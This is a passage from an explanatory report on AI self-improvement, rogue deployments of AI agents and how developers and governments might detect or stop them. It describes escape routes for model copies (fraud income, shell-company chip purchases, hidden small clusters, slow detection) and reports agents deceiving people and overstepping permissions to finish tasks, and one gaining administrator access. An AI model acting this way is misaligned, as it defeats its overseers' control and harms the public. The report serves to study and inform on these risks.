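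*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. With only 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between about 40 and 60 per cent, so the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, newer models did no better. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although models' other abilities had advanced rapidly.

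*TASTE* covers safety proposals, and ways to make training cheaper may be easier to judge because their results can be measured as a number. It also tests judgment over a longer horizon than Anthropic's next-step test, where the judge knew how the session had ended. Still, it is the best direct evidence that people contribute something agents lack. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and that taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire.

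Checking the results takes people too. Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. It now has Claude review every change, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science generally. A company can remove this bottleneck by checking less, but then it will not know whether its latest model is an improvement.

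The size of such bottlenecks sets a limit on the speed-up, a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI does a share f of the work and does it s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 26 per cent, this speed-up factor could not exceed 1.35, even if Claude's part took no time. With f at 90 per cent, it could reach 10. The actual speed-up at Anthropic may be above 1.35 because Claude also helps with the work that people lead.

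### When a feedback loop speeds up

Good's intelligence explosion requires improvements to make later improvements come faster. Suppose each step in a model's ability multiplies the speed of research by s and the work needed for the next step by h. Then each step takes h/s times as long as the one before. The table starts with a 12-month step and assumes that each step makes research 1.5 times faster.

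| Work needed for the next step | h/s | Length of the first five steps, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 0.8 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.8 times as much | 1.2 | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, 24.9 |

Progress accelerates if h is smaller than s and slows if h is larger. In the top row, the steps shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. No real process can do that, so something must eventually raise h or lower s.

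A fixed delay in each step is enough to keep research from accelerating without limit. Suppose 3 of the original 12 months go on training runs that better research cannot shorten, and only the other 9 shrink by a fifth with each step. The first four steps then take 12, 10.2, 8.8 and 7.6 months, and no later step takes less than 3. Research would level off at about four times its original speed, which could still be far too fast for people to supervise.

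The measurements so far are not enough to tell which row applies. Google's pace has stayed steady despite more AI, compute and investment, which suggests that progress has been getting harder about as fast as the means of achieving it have improved. Anthropic's pace has doubled, as it would after some steps in the top row, but a useful new tool could also have caused a one-time doubling. Telling continuing acceleration from a single jump would require several more measurements by the same method. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

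### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts sharply earlier on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all its authors wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless progress was deliberately and substantially slowed. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, so the forecast depends on the top row of the table applying for at least another year.

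Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave similar dates at a conference in Berkeley in August. Both said that recursive self-improvement might come in 2027 or 2028, as 鲍 reported in *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. They know of unpublished results, but their companies also need investors to believe in the prospect.

The forecasting company FutureSearch is more sceptical, at least about Google. It gives a roughly 31 per cent chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing an alert threshold for automated AI research before the end of 2027. This forecast is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's because it requires Google both to cross the threshold and to announce it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan do not assume that automated research would lead to superintelligence.

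Predicting that AI will fully replace human researchers in 2027 seems overconfident given the *TASTE* results and the wide range of METR's estimate. The trend towards agents doing most routine research is much better supported, and it does not require them to develop good research taste.

### Research skill on somebody else's chips

A system that did all its company's research would no longer need people to improve it, but it would still stop if the company switched off the compute. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that agents already control part of the compute Google uses to develop new versions of Gemini, but Google assigned them that compute and can take it back.

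Self-improvement also depends on investors. 鲍 reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement the central investment case behind the industry's capital spending and admitted that AI revenue does not yet cover that spending. If investors withdrew their funding, a self-improving system would run short of chips, however good its research was.

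A skilled research agent that escaped from its company could still rewrite its tools and retrain small models. Its skill would bring it closer to independence mainly by making capable models cheaper to train. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose training a given model costs $500 million today and better methods cut that cost by three quarters each year. After four years it would cost about $2 million, which a successful criminal group could afford, and perhaps an agent with a good income could too. Companies with large data centres could use the same methods to build far more capable models, so the escaped agent would improve but remain behind them.

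An AI system that is good at research could gain influence inside the company that operates it without becoming independent of that company. Anthropic warns that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. The operator could still shut the system down, but if agents had written the training code, chosen the experiments and checked the results, it would have to rely on those same agents to learn that anything was wrong.

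## Whether an independent system could be stopped

An operator can stop an agent immediately by cutting off its compute, as long as the agent runs on machines the operator controls and somebody knows it needs to be stopped. If copies are running elsewhere, people have to find them first.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored the models.

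METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

When progress was easy to check, the agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, but they were much worse at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills they would need to hide. The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it, but METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios. The companies' monitoring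 had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied.

METR thought that reading the models' reasoning was likely to work, because the best models still had to write it out on hard tasks. That may no longer be true, given what Lindsey reported about unwritten reasoning in Claude Mythos 5.2. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

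METR discloses the concessions it made to get this access. A company could drop out without the public knowing at any point before it approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the detail highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These concessions would tend to make companies look safer than they are, so they cast more doubt on the finding that rogue deployments would be fragile than on the finding that agents could start them.

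### How fast a company can react

The Hugging Face incident came a few months later. OpenAI had launched those agents itself, so they were not fully a rogue deployment, but the company took nine days to learn that they were inside another company's servers. METR's reassuring conclusion applies to a company that is already investigating, and in July the investigation started late.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring it has since introduced. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Research models stop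 producing output within 35 seconds of being ordered to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The whole process should therefore take about an hour from when the monitor detects something, far less than nine days, with nearly all of that hour spent deciding whether to stop. The agents in Palisade's experiments needed about the same time to make a successful copy, although a leading model's weights would be harder to get out and slower to move.

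OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitors. A company whose rivals don't monitor their systems this way has an incentive to cut back on it, just as Hendrycks described for human supervision.

### Copies on other people's machines

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), METR examined what could stop copies of a capable model from multiplying if its weights were outside human control. It found no decisive barrier to very large numbers of copies. They could make money through fraud. A 5 per cent share of the money made from business email scams, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Copies could buy chips through shell companies and run them in many small hidden clusters, so that losing one would not expose the others.

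It would be difficult to keep chips from independent AI systems. Shops sell gaming cards that can run smaller models, and an agent could pay people to buy or receive them. If some countries tightened their rules, sellers elsewhere might still supply the cards. Even well-resourced police forces have rarely eliminated criminal networks that operate as separate cells, and AI systems organized the same way might be similarly hard to eliminate.

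Defenders might also be slow to notice a copy. Air and colleagues point out that their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each machine differently, and that large model files and busy AI chips are normal in the industry. They cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. By the earlier estimate from their results, a copy might need up to 17 hours to make another. At that rate, the number of copies could double 14 times in ten days, from one to about 16,000. Real copies would run out of suitable servers well before that, but the example shows why it matters whether people remove copies faster than new ones appear.

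The main counter-argument is that companies and governments own nearly all the leading chips, so they can search for rogue copies using more capable models than the copies can run. A larger rogue population would also be easier to find, because it would buy more hardware and commit more fraud. Preventing fraud is difficult, but authorities could make it much harder to spend the proceeds on large amounts of computing.

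Suppose, using invented numbers, that rogue copies hold 1 per cent of the world's AI chips when governments cut off their supply of new chips, and that the world's total doubles every year. After three years the copies would hold 0.125 per cent, even if none of their chips had failed. They could not keep up with companies training new models on the other 99.9 per cent.

Both arguments may be right, because a hidden population of AI copies can survive without ever growing large enough to compete. It could still commit fraud and attack computer systems for years. It would become more dangerous if AI companies slowed down for safety reasons, since the copies would have no reason to slow down too. Escaped copies would therefore make it riskier for governments to agree to a pause, even though they might want one most after an escape.

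### Emergency measures and what they would cost

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and across the whole world. It assumes a far more extreme case than a few thousand copies committing fraud. Its rogue AI has spread worldwide, threatens humanity and can function without human maintainers, which no present system can do.

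The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulse induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. A strong pulse reaches only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. A building with metal siding and no windows reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the launch for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

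Shutting down the internet would be meant to stop copies of an AI system from spreading and coordinating. One method is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. If all 13 went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, once the records stored on other servers had expired. People would find the internet nearly unusable, but a program could keep using the numerical addresses.

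Another method is to have the largest network operators withdraw the routes that carry traffic between networks, but most of those operators are probably outside the United States. Physically cutting connections would be even slower, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. Any of these methods would also disrupt banks, emergency services and factories. The copies would keep running on their machines, and people would have to find them and shut them down without the internet.

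Vermeer thinks the third option, using AI against AI, is more likely to work than the others, though still speculative. One kind of program would spread to the same machines as the rogue AI and use up their processing time. Another would find the copies and delete them. The defenders would again have an advantage, because the hunting program could use whole data centres while its target had to take whatever compute it could find. But a program with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might escape control itself, and restrictions that prevented this might make it lose.

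Cutting the power to one data centre or region would do far less damage, and Vermeer expects local measures like this to be better whenever the authorities know where the target is. Such measures might be enough to stop a system that still depends on rented servers and human repair crews.

Authorities would also have to identify who or what was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought present capabilities would not be enough, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. The July incident shows that uncertainty about the attacker is realistic, since OpenAI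 did not say it was responsible until eight days after Hugging Face had shut the intruders out.

### What developers count as a warning sign

Because emergency measures are this poor, much depends on noticing the danger earlier. AI companies publish frameworks that name dangerous abilities and specify what the company will do when a model develops them. The table compares how three developers treat the two abilities most relevant to independence. The Google DeepMind entry describes the company's September 2025 framework.

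| Developer | Replication | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A subject for research that does not decide releases | A superhuman research scientist, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
| Anthropic | Not among the capability thresholds for its third safety level | Progress at twice the earlier pace |
| Google DeepMind | No separate threshold | Progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams |

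OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split an older category called model autonomy into three. It kept self-improvement as a tracked category, which can block a release, because a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration could do irreversible harm. It moved replication to a research category because the account of how that ability would lead to severe harm was not mature enough. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

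This change is less lax than it looks, because OpenAI's definition of replication covers only harm that a model causes without using any other tracked ability. A model that spreads by breaking into computers, as Palisade's agents did, would fall under the cybersecurity thresholds instead. The change leaves a gap for copies that fund themselves through ordinary fraud and rent their servers, which METR considered feasible in a 2024 analysis.

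Anthropic originally required the safeguards of its third safety level for any model capable of autonomous replication. Air and colleagues recount that in 2024 the company replaced this trigger with a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to further testing and faster preparation. In 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed replication from the thresholds for that level.

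The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and mentions self-replication as one possible source. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to meet the code, defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The framework lists deception and self-improvement among the causes, but not replication.

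The framework grades models in three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory apart from the risks of self-improvement. A model in the top tier outperforms leading experts on most complex projects and can gather resources despite active countermeasures. It is also stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. Such a model could hide its stealth, so a company that waited for clear evidence of this ability might never get any. OpenAI partly allows for this, since it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that the model had done so.

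### The Beijing red lines

Scientists from China and Western countries proposed a much simpler standard at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They said in a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They counted creating a new system of similar or greater ability as copying. Yoshua Bengio was among the signatories.

If the red line is read literally, AI systems have crossed the part about copying, as Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's chain of copies. The researchers had approved the experiment, but the red line concerns what a system can do, and anyone can download that model. No government or company had committed to any response.

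The part about improvement is harder to apply. Claude does a growing share of the research behind its successors, but people at Anthropic approve and supervise that work. A company could hand nearly all of the research to AI without crossing this line, as long as a person still gave formal approval and some help.

### Whether the warning would come in time

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached Critical, the higher of the company's two cybersecurity levels. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. An unreleased model of the same family had already gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, almost three weeks before the company recognised that this ability might be critical.

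Outside experts had already asked whether the agents in the July incident crossed the threshold. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the agents had not crossed it, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's whole operating system. If experts cannot agree whether such an incident counts, the threshold is too vague to give a dependable warning.

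The warning led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI released Astra in September. Its framework requires a halt at the Critical level only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without them, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

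The thresholds for self-improvement are harder to measure. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the framework leaves both "several months" and a generation of models undefined. If several months means six, a company working at five times the 2024 pace would make two and a half years' worth of progress, measured at that pace, before meeting the threshold. The essay adds that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. It proposes that an independent body order a halt once models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months.

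Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up would give an earlier warning, but the company may be unable to tell when it has crossed that threshold. METR's October estimate of the company's speed-up was close to the threshold but too uncertain to show whether the true figure was above or below it, and not all of the speed-up came from AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that depends less on such measurements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would combine this with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

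A wait of this length would limit a company to between four and six such steps a year, however good its models became at research. It would add little to a development cycle that takes a year but would double one that had shrunk to two or three months, so it would matter most when people had the least time to react. Somebody would still have to decide which models count as much stronger, and a company could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements.

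Outside testers would have to work quickly. METR published its report on the four companies about three months after its assessment period began. An assessment that took as long would finish around the end of a 90-day wait and too late for a 60-day one. METR also had the companies' cooperation. The rule would not affect anyone who had stolen a model's weights, or a developer in a country that had not adopted it.

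OpenAI went further on 30 November. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would address the weakness that Engels and colleagues measured in the oversight of stronger systems, but it would require companies to stop at a level of capability that their rivals might be willing to exceed.
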